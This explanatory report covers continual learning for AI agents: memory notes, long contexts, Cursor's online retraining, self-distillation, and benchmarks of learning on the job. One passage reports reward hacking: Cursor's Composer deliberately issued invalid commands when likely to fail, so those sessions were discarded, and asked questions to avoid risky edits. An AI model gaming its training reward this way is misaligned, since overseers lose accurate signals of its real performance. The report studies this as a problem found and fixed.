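The August 2026 predictions give more weight to the leading company's advantage. The best model would attract the most demanding work, learn from it and get better still. A company that kept a new model to itself for four months, as Anthropic had with Mythos, would lose four months of learning. Customers would also find it harder to leave. At present, a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. If the model had learned about the customer's business for months, switching would be like replacing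 an experienced employee with a new one. AI companies could then charge more, or reserve their best models for customers who let them train on their work. These predictions are hard to reconcile with Patel's earlier view that competitors would quickly catch up, but both could be partly right, since a rival could copy the method in weeks but not the months of experience.

Dwarkesh Patel also predicts trouble for safety rules that rely on testing a model before release. If the weights change every day, passing a test in January doesn't show that the model is safe in March. He suggests inspecting the company monthly or quarterly instead. Developers would also have to stop users from deliberately teaching a model bad behaviour that spread to everyone else. Models would become less alike as more of them learned from different experiences.

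The cost of personal weights is a problem for Patel's own example. Computers run a model efficiently when they use the same weights to answer thousands of requests at once. Patel estimates the ideal number for one large model at more than 2,400. A big company might generate that many requests for its own weights, but a single user probably wouldn't, and might pay over 100 times as much for the same computing. Small add-on sets of weights could avoid this extra cost if they could hold everything the model needed to learn. Otherwise, a bank could have an AI that learns on the job long before a podcaster could afford one.

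### Which jobs the argument fits

An executive assistant has to learn which meetings the boss will skip, which callers can interrupt her and how blunt she likes her emails to be. Nobody writes most of this down, and the assistant can't learn it at another workplace. If a model already writes good emails and handles a calendar reliably, the lack of continual learning could well be what prevents it from doing the job. Patel's video editor has the same need to learn, but a model that scores 5 to 7 out of 10 may also lack editing skill.

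Learning on the job matters less for reviewing contracts at a large law firm. Thousands of lawyers share most of the skills, past contracts record many of the firm's preferences, and each new task comes with its own documents, so fine-tuning and access to the files could cover much of the work. Learning on the job matters even less for a translator who serves a different client every day.

Programming falls between the assistant's job and the contract reviewer's. The code shows an agent how a system works, but often not why the team built it that way. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the session summary left out the reason for it. A code comment explaining the reason might have prevented that, if someone had thought to write one.

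Patel's premise that many jobs depend on local knowledge a developer can't supply in advance largely survives the replies. His claim that such knowledge is the main source of workers' value holds better for the assistant than for the contract reviewer. His claim that models can't learn from feedback is wrong within a session, as his own essay writing showed. Over months of work, the claim's truth depends on whether notes, long contexts and retraining can preserve what the model learned.

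## Notes, long contexts and retraining as substitutes

When the finance team told its agent in January to report revenue after refunds, the agent's weights didn't change. The instruction could still reach February's session if software saved it as text and reloaded it, if the context window were long enough to hold both months, or if a developer later trained it into the weights. Each method loses something different, and their costs vary greatly.

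### Notes, skill files and summaries

The cheapest method is to write things down. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to the diaries and whiteboards that help people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. Claude and ChatGPT summarise past conversations and load the summaries at the start of new ones. Coding agents also load a file of standing instructions, typically named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of work, such as closing the month's accounts. The agent opens it only when that work comes up, so it takes up little of the context window the rest of the time.

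Writing a good note is hard because the agent has to predict what a fresh copy of itself will need and won't already know. If it writes "exclude refunds", February's copy might leave refunds out of the calculation and report revenue before refunds, when the team wanted them subtracted.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe Spark, a stricter system developed by their firm, The Memory Company. An agent can't save anything during a task, which keeps confident mistakes out of the store. Afterwards it finds out whether it succeeded and writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", including any exact values that mattered. If it failed and nobody has supplied the right answer, it can record only what to avoid. Later agents search these rules and report which ones helped, and Spark uses those reports to rank the rules. The rules raised success rates on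 simulated banking tasks, even though the agents could already search all the bank's policies.

Summaries cause a different problem, because compaction (replacing a full window with a summary) can drop the reason for a decision. Patel complained on Dwarkesh Podcast that Claude Code had undone an optimisation because of this. Suppose he and the agent had found that saving records in batches of 500 stopped a program from running out of memory. If the summary includes the batching but not the memory problem, the batching looks like a needless complication, and a programmer tidying the code would remove it.

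Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that this was "super annoying" but had obvious fixes. Recording the reason alongside each decision would help, but only if someone recognises at the time that the reason is important and can put it into words. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and dropped rules about how the model should behave. A missing rule is worse than a missing fact in one respect, because the agent has no reason to look for it.

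### Fitting six months into the window

A longer context window removes the need to choose what to keep. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become worth their pay. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* considers whether a model could hold those six months of experience in its window.

For some jobs, a context window could nearly hold 1,000 hours of work. At 2,000 words an hour, that is about 2 million words, and some models already have windows of a million tokens or more. But an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, according to Patel, so the footage a video editor watches in 1,000 hours would need a window of a billion tokens. Even the 2 million words would take up about 650 gigabytes of memory on Llama 3 70B, if each word were one token. Newer designs need less because they compress the stored context or have the model read only parts of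 it.

The model also has to use what is in its context window. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel that performance can fall when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then runs it with long ones. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 9 billion weights on generated conversations, with about a million tokens for each of eight users. The model answered 51.9% of questions correctly when the prompt contained its own notes on the conversations, and 64.0% when the prompt contained the correct notes supplied with the test. Better notes would have helped, but the model still got more than a third of the questions wrong with correct ones. A leading model would presumably do better.

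### Retraining on everyone's work

Cursor's Tab model, with its 400 million requests a day, learns from the edits that programmers accept or reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns these reactions into rewards. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

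0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is the same principle as subtracting points for wrong answers on a factual test. The training needs reactions to the current version, so Cursor releases a version, collects the data, adjusts the weights and repeats. Releasing each version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

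Cursor now does something similar with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each round of training uses billions of tokens from real sessions and takes about five hours, including tests to catch a version that has got worse. In a comparison on real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

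Composer also learned bad habits. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Later, it started asking questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

This method works because millions of sessions teach much the same lesson. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers who each make 500 requests a day. They supply 50,000 of the 400 million requests, or one in 8,000. If they like long variable names and most other programmers like short ones, their rejections will barely affect the weights. The shared model might still follow the firm's style by matching its existing code, and training on everyone's reactions could make it better at that. But it won't learn that this firm plans to retire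 a database in March.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each would match its users more closely but have far less feedback to learn from, and Composer's training already needs large batches of data because the feedback is so noisy.

### Teaching the model what it learned in a session

Models learn efficiently in context, so it would help to move what they learn there into the weights. On-policy self-distillation tries to do this with two copies of the same model, a teacher that has the session in its context window and a student that does not. This can work because a model can sometimes judge text better than it could have written it unaided, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In mathematics, the teacher might see the correct answer, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026)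 describes. For learning on the job, the teacher would see a past session or a correction.

1. The student answers a question without seeing the session.
2. The teacher goes through the student's answer token by token. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity to reduce, or loss, is:

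L(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( T(· | c, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ S_θ(· | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here, q is the question, c is the session, y is the student's answer, and θ is the student's weights. T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and E is the average over questions and the student's answers. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It adds up T × ln(T/S) over all possible tokens, and is zero when T and S match.

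Suppose the question is which revenue figure belongs in February's report, and the only plausible next words are "net" (after refunds) and "gross" (before refunds). The teacher has seen January's instruction.

| | "net" | "gross" | KL from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Student before training | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.36 |
| Student partway through | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Student after training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

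The second row comes from 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30. If the next word is "revenue" and both copies already give it the same probability, the loss there is zero and nothing needs to change. Training on the transcript itself would also teach the model to reproduce its greetings and dead ends. RLVR would need a program to check the answer, and would give all of it a single score.

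Self-distillation works without a checker, but only if the teacher has learned the right lesson. If the agent misread January's instruction, training would make the misreading permanent. Another weakness, Patel points out, is that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer follows from it, so the teacher's probabilities for the remaining words are of little use. One possible fix is for the teacher to rewrite the answer from the mistake onward.

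Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the method to teach a model with 7 billion weights about natural disasters in 2025 from Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens. The trained model got 89% of direct questions completely right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles alone. A model that received the correct article with each question scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the method scored 98%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. In another experiment, a model trained with the method learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged them.

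The method took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It did not beat fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too poor at learning in context to be a good teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left learning from ordinary users' conversations to future work. An office agent would mostly have to learn from such conversations, in which people change their minds and give vague instructions.

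In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) trained 27 versions of a model, showing the teacher a worked solution, feedback on an attempt, or a rephrased question. How far the model moved from its original behaviour usually depended much more on the kind of help than on its source. Scores on the new task rose by as much as 49.5 percentage points, while the average over five tests of other abilities fell by no more than 3. Some individual scores fell further, including a drop of 8.3 points on a test of following instructions. Each version went through only one round of training, whereas an agent that learned every day would go through hundreds.

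In *Cortex*, ByteDance researchers Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) made 50 factual changes, one after another, to a model with 14 billion weights. For each change, the model wrote questions that the new information might help answer, then trained itself to answer them without that information in view. Each update added a few units to the network and left the existing weights alone. After all 50, the model retained 88.9% of the improvement that came from seeing the facts in context, and 99.8% of its performance on other things. If seeing the facts had raised its accuracy from 20% to 80%, it would score about 73% without them in context. These are very good results, but most jobs require far more than 50 facts.

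### Personal weights or searchable notes?

Fang and colleagues directly compared self-distillation with saved notes. They gave each of eight users a small set of add-on weights and trained it after every session. They asked test questions right after the relevant session and repeated them up to 80 sessions later.

| Where the memory is | Correct straight away | Correct 80 sessions later |
|---|---|---|
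| Personal weights | 59.9% | 32.4% |
| Notes that the model searches | 47.8% | 40.1% |

The notes overtook the weights after about 20 sessions, or about a month for an assistant that has one session every working day.

The weights had another disadvantage. A model can search its notes to check whether they mention someone's salary, but it can't check its weights in the same way. When asked for details that users had never given, the model with personal weights sometimes made up salaries and body weights. It usually declined to answer, but only because its training had included questions whose correct answer was that nobody had recorded the information. Without those examples, its score on such questions fell from 88% to 1%.

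Here, replaying old examples during training helped the model remember older facts but made it much worse at handling changes, because old answers can reteach outdated facts. If a user has moved house, for example, replaying last year's answer restores the old address.

The best system used both kinds of memory, which raised the score to 66.1%. The model with the personal weights answered first, and a checker compared its answer with the notes. If the notes didn't support the answer, the original model answered again from the notes.

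The advantage of personal weights over putting all the notes in the prompt seems to shrink as models get larger. In accuracy, it was 9.4 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 8.0 points with 9 billion, and only 1.2 points with 27 billion. Leading models are probably much larger, so personal weights may give them no advantage in accuracy.

Cost is another obstacle. Training on a user's history takes a lot of processing at first, but each later question needs little because the prompt contains no notes. Fang and colleagues estimate from token counts that this saves money after about 600 questions if the alternative is to read all the notes every time, and after on the order of 100,000 if the alternative is to search them. Neither figure includes the computing for the training itself. Few individuals would ever ask 100,000 questions, and Fang and colleagues conclude that this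 kind of memory suits knowledge that thousands of people use, such as a common workflow.

### Practising in a simulation

Patel has suggested that a model could learn more from scarce experience by "dreaming", or practising in simulations it builds of its user's work. After a difficult month-end, the finance agent might invent 1,000 sets of accounts with refunds, late invoices and duplicate payments, work through them, and train on its successes.

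The precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing program that makes up for limited experience with extra computing. For every step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours.

An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. An agent that had misunderstood the refunds instruction would build the mistake into all 1,000 sets of accounts, and practising on them would reinforce it. The people are especially hard to simulate. Cursor trains Composer on real sessions partly because programmers are much harder to imitate than their computers. Patel calls dreaming speculative and expects it to use huge amounts of computing.

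### Networks that learn at several speeds

A different approach is to redesign the network so that it learns while it runs. Google researchers working on Nested Learning have proposed adding memory that lasts longer than the context window but changes more easily than ordinary weights.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Hope, a design that replaces the network's fixed layers with blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. The fast blocks pick up new information, and the slower ones can gradually absorb it. An earlier design, Titans, updates a separate memory network, making larger changes when the input is surprising and letting old information fade.

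In the most relevant experiment, the researchers put these blocks into a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model then had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot most of the first language when it moved on to the second. With blocks running at three speeds, it did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

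That is encouraging, but the largest Hope model built from scratch had only 1.3 billion weights, and ordinary models were still better at recalling details from short texts. Hope's memory doesn't grow as the history gets longer, which would solve the storage problem of very long windows. But almost all of its weights can change during a session, so each user would need a separate copy, with the high running costs of personal weights. Hope may also need different training data. Books and websites contain few records of someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so they give a model little practice at learning that way.

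### What products do now

| Product | What lasts after a session | Who benefits from a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in Claude and ChatGPT | Summaries of conversations | One user |
| Coding agents such as Claude Code | Instruction files and skill files | People working on the same project |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes and searchable earlier windows | Whoever continues the work |
| Spark | Rules in a shared store | Every agent connected to the store |
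| Cursor Tab and Composer | Changes to the weights | All users of the model |

Products that store text can record a firm's refund decision within seconds, and a person can read and correct the record. Cursor updates its models' weights within hours, but only towards what works for its users as a whole. The start-up Engram also aims to change the weights. A firm can already pay for its own fine-tuned model, if it can accept the damage from frequent updates that O'Neill described.

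### Would a better memory be enough?

Some people expect ordinary improvements to make changes to the weights unnecessary, as models write better notes, search them more reliably and have longer context windows. Suppose an agent sets aside half of a million-token window for essential notes and adds 2,000 tokens every working day. It would fill that space in 250 working days, or about a year. By then a newer model would probably have a longer window, and it could shorten the notes it inherited.

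One advantage of notes is that other models can read them. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when Tablan and colleagues gave it the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. Sonnet gained about 7 points from Mistral's rules. Personal weights usually work only with the model they were made for, so a firm would have to repeat the training each time it switched models.

But an agent can remember a job and still be bad at it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, distinguishes very long memory, which he expects in 2026 or 2027, from the "first day on the job" problem of mastering unfamiliar work. Suppose an agent joins a firm that insures racehorses. It might remember every claim and correction for a year and still be unable to judge a new horse's X-rays. Nesov thinks mastering such work would take reinforcement learning on the obscure things that particular agent deals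 with. If so, the first products with a long memory might bring in only modest revenue.

To tell whether a model lacks memory or ability, Zhang and colleagues measure how much better it does when the relevant information is in its context window. A large improvement means the model can use the information but doesn't retain it, so a better memory would help. If the model still does badly even with that information, it may lack the ability to do the work.

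Published results on the banking tasks that Tablan and colleagues used suggest that both problems matter. The best models completed about 25% of the tasks when they had to search for the bank's policies, and about 40% when the prompt contained the relevant ones. Perfect retrieval would therefore have added about 15 percentage points and left about 60% of the tasks undone. A record of past mistakes might still help with some of those, because it would contain experience that policy documents lack.

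### Could agents run their own retraining?

Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a large group of agents could provide the practice that notes can't. In his comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a "corporation-within-a-corporation" whose agents would study records of their own work and talk to customers to find out which skills they lacked. They would then do the work of thousands of engineers, building training environments, practising in them and updating the model they all share. Kokotajlo expects developers to move towards this gradually, by updating their models monthly, then weekly and eventually daily.

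Cursor's five-hour cycle already resembles this, although people run it and it covers only programming. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested a related arrangement to Patel, in which specialised agents do different jobs and a central model learns from all of them.

Such a group could probably learn to read X-rays of horses, because many vets and insurers need that skill. But, as with Patel's podcast, it would have too little experience to learn how one insurer's senior partner likes to negotiate. Notes could cover some of that, and the rest would depend on how much an agent can learn from a few conversations.

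The group would also have to choose its own rewards, and Composer's invalid commands show how easily that choice can go wrong. Cursor's staff could spot the problem because they were watching a single product. A group training itself for thousands of jobs would need reliable ways to tell whether it was getting better at the work or only at earning the reward.

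## Tests of whether AI agents learn from experience

An agent that does better work in February than in January may not have learned anything. February's work might have been easier, or the developer might have released a better model in between. To show that experience caused the improvement, a test has to compare the agent with a copy that does the same February work without January's experience.

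### What a sound test needs

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tasks in such a test must also share something that an agent can discover as it works but couldn't have learned in training, and that the agent must get enough feedback to discover it. Giving an agent the questions from an ordinary benchmark one after another doesn't meet these requirements, because benchmark writers try to make each question independent of the others.

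In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries, so it helps to remember these quirks. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, and the agent has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

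Asawa and colleagues run each agent with and without its memory of earlier questions, and calculate:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (highest possible score − score without memory)

An agent that scores 20 out of 100 without memory and 40 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 20 of the 80 points it was missing. An agent that scores 80 both times has a gain of zero, even though 80 is twice the first agent's score with memory.

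A sound test also checks whether the agent has lost earlier abilities, most directly by repeating old tasks. Asawa and colleagues instead measure performance on the first question after each change in a task, when only older knowledge can help. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on these questions, even with its full history in the context window. Most of its improvement seems to have come from repeated practice on one version of a task.

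### High scores and large gains

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain in the first round, 25.4%, with the full record of its earlier work in its context window. Its gains were clear in forecasting sales and monitoring radio signals, but very small in programming, poker and analysing studies of disease. Claude Opus 4.7, which cost more to run, gained 19.5%. Developers have since released several stronger models.

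In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested some of those newer models on 20 text games with hidden rules that nobody could guess. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. Each agent played each game five or ten times. In the table, 100 is the highest possible score or an estimate of it, and the improvement is the average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few.

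| Player | Best score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 9.2 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Best student at each game | 84.3 | 21.6 |

Among the models run in OpenCode, an open-source program for running coding agents, Opus 5.5 scored highest but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. Li and colleagues also ran Opus 5 in simpler software, with and without a record of its earlier attempts. Its score rose by 11.4 points with the record and fell by 5.1 without it, which is good evidence that the record caused the improvement.

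In Li and colleagues' tests, the average student scored far below most of the agents and improved less. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat every agent, but for each game they picked the best of 21 to 30 students after seeing the scores. The average student is a better guide to how an agent would compare with an ordinary new employee, although the students weren't allowed to write code and may have tried less hard than someone learning a new job.

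In half of the games, the characters or layout changed with every attempt while the rules stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared these with fixed versions. The changes cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement from 4.9 points per attempt to 2.2, but Opus 5's only from 4.1 to 3.5. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to a new one, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. An agent with a real job would need to learn as Opus 5 did, because it would rarely have the same client from one month to the next.

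### Five assignments in a row

The *Continual Learning Exam* uses much more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task is a sequence of five assignments, called levels. In one task, a team's chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent has to find out which later bug fixes affect the chip, measure one of the bugs, adapt the fixes to the old design, check its security, and then write a notice for customers who own the faulty chips.

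The agents work with real files and 19 simulated applications, including email and Slack. Another agent grades each submission against a checklist with an average of 27 requirements, and the submission passes only if it meets them all. An agent that fails a level can't attempt the rest of that sequence, and the remaining levels count as failures.

The exam tests 17 combinations of model and software. The models' weights stay fixed, but the agents can keep notes and skills from one task to the next. Each combination takes the whole exam twice. In the first run, it gets one try at each level. In the second, an agent that fails is told which part of the checklist it failed and can submit once more. The table shows five of the combinations.

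| Agent | Levels passed with one try | Levels passed with feedback and a second try | Sequences completed in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 28 of 120 |
| Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 23 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 21 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 19 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenClaw | 18.7% | 24.0% | 7 of 120 |

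Scores rose for 16 of the 17 combinations, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The gain came from feedback and a second try, so it doesn't measure how much agents learned from earlier work. An agent that forgot everything after each level could still benefit from a second try at the next one.

In the second run, the median share of tasks passed fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents failed to learn, because the fifth level has about twice as many requirements as the first, and an agent reaches it only by passing the other four. Agents that passed one level also became more likely to pass the next, with the median rising from 55% after the first level to 80% after the fourth. Since only the tasks that suited the agent were left by then, the rise isn't clear evidence of learning.

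The levels are meant to draw on five kinds of knowledge from earlier work: skills with tools, information in files, strategies, users' preferences and professional rules. There are no separate results for each kind, so the exam doesn't show which carried over. Its designers also didn't run a comparison without memory, though they describe one in which, before each new task, they would erase whatever the agent had kept and hold everything else the same.

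The software around a model made a large difference to the results. The six models that ran in both programs passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second run with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. But Hermes-Agent also used nearly twice as many tokens, and better memory is only one possible reason for the higher pass rate.

### Learning from corrections at a bank

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 simulated banking requests. Each request came up four times, in a different conversation each time. As a baseline, one version remembered nothing between attempts. A second learned only whether it had succeeded, and a third also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The researchers skipped the second version for Claude Sonnet 5 to save money.

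| What the agent learned from | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Whether it had succeeded | 10.3% | Not tested |
| The correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

These averages understate the eventual improvement because they include the first attempt, when the agent had no lessons about that request. With corrections, Sonnet solved 26 of the 97 requests on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. After solving a request, it solved the same one again on the next attempt 83% of the time. But it still failed about half of the requests on the fourth attempt, even though it had already seen the right actions for most of them.

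Spark is the researchers' own product, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They released their data and test software, which lets others check it. They ran each condition only once. The feedback in the tests was also always correct, while a busy supervisor's feedback would sometimes be wrong.

A more serious limitation is that the agents faced the same requests again. By the end of the first round, Spark held lessons from most of the other requests, yet first-round scores were about the same as without memory. The lessons helped with requests the agent had seen before but apparently not with different ones. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each request in the test depends on its own rule. If they are right, the test shows that an agent can learn to handle a particular request but can't show whether it gets better at banking.

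### When experience makes an agent worse

Experience can also lower an agent's score. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, January 2026) tested agents as interns in a simulated company. On the second day, the agents got the same kinds of task with different details, along with notes on what they had missed on the first. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, where 1 means it completed every step. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.36 to 0.33.

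The fall came from the easy tasks, where GPT-4o's score dropped from 0.61 to 0.50. On the hard tasks it rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24. Fu and colleagues suggest that the agents made few mistakes on easy tasks the first day, so they had little to learn from, and their notes then misled them when the details changed. When people gave GPT-4o hints on some of the hard tasks, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, so it could use a good lesson but was poor at working one out for itself.

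GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The study also didn't include a second day without notes for comparison, so part of the fall could be due to chance or harder details.

Newer models can still draw the wrong lesson. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. Opus 5, running in a system that rewrites its own instructions, combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. The system then wrote a rule against ever combining gems of that grade or the next one up, which ruled out combinations it had never tried. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three attempts, out of a possible 791.

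Keeping the full record avoids this problem because the agent can look up what happened. In Asawa and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and only 7.8% with notes it wrote for itself. But when Li and colleagues tried several kinds of memory on Opus 5, summaries of lessons improved its play about as much as full records did.

Skills that agents write for themselves have similarly mixed results. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains, each with 100 linked tasks of increasing difficulty. Working through them in order generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a model repeatedly condensed its memories. The condensed memories helped at first, but eventually the model did worse than it would have with no memory, a decline that a short test could miss.

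### Learning an unfamiliar game within a session

Agents have improved fastest at learning within a single session. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced abstract games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. A player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win in few moves. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, so an agent can't rely on facts from its training.

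When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

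In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, ARC Prize lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The model's weights were the same in both, so the way it kept track of its work limited its score on the standard setup.

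OpenAI had run into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official setup. That setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that a test should run a model the way its products do. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies. The standard setup is better for comparing models, but an employer choosing a product would probably learn more from a setup that runs the model as the product does.

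GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It did this by turning its observations into compact logical rules, written in its own shorthand.

But a model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 even if it forgot everything at the end of each game. It never has to recall what it learned months earlier, recognise that an old rule no longer applies, or pick out one useful lesson from thousands. The games also give quick, consistent feedback, which many jobs don't.

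### Would these gains matter in a job?

A gain as large as Sonnet's at the simulated bank could save a real one a lot of time. Suppose a person takes 20 minutes to handle a request, or 3 minutes to check an agent's work. Without the agent, 100 requests take 2,000 minutes. An agent that gets a quarter of them right reduces that to 1,800, because the person has to check all 100 and redo 75. If the agent learns to get half of them right, the total falls to 1,300 minutes, and the time saved rises from 200 minutes to 700. The corrections the agent learns from come from the person's work on the failed requests.

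That would make the agent a much better assistant, but the bank would still need someone to check every request, since half of the agent's answers would be wrong. The gain would be smaller if many requests were new, as the first-round results suggest.

The tests are also short compared with a job. The agents at the simulated bank saw each request four times, and Fu and colleagues' interns worked for two days. Asawa and colleagues' longest sequence has 90 steps, which they note is shorter than many real deployments would be. An assistant who handles 20 requests a day would deal with about 2,500 in six months. Small gains could add up over that time, or bad notes could accumulate and cancel them out.

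Nobody seems to have published the six-month comparison of a person and a model that would test Patel's claim directly. The existing results suggest that agents' learning will be useful first in work where similar cases recur and someone can quickly check the answer. Customer service at a bank fits that description much better than editing Patel's podcast.

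## What stops AI on paid work

When a client would refuse an AI agent's work, it is usually because the work is poor or unfinished. The most direct evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, freelancers on Upwork supplied the projects, and the median one had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

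### Why clients turn work down

In the first round, in 2025, the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs found amateurish work, such as childlike drawings, in 45.6% of the failures. In 35.7%, something was missing, such as the end of a video. In 17.6%, files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The shares add up to more than 100% because some projects failed in more than one way.

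By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best result to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was misshapen. Udari Sehwag, who works on the index, says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that an AI can design a beautiful window, but nobody will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong.

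Part of the rise came from giving the agents better resources. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $30 for the first agents. At that limit, it would cost three-quarters of the median freelancer's fee, not counting the cost of having someone check the work.

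Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music well, a task a skilled person does quickly. An employer therefore can't tell which tasks to give AI just from how long they take people.

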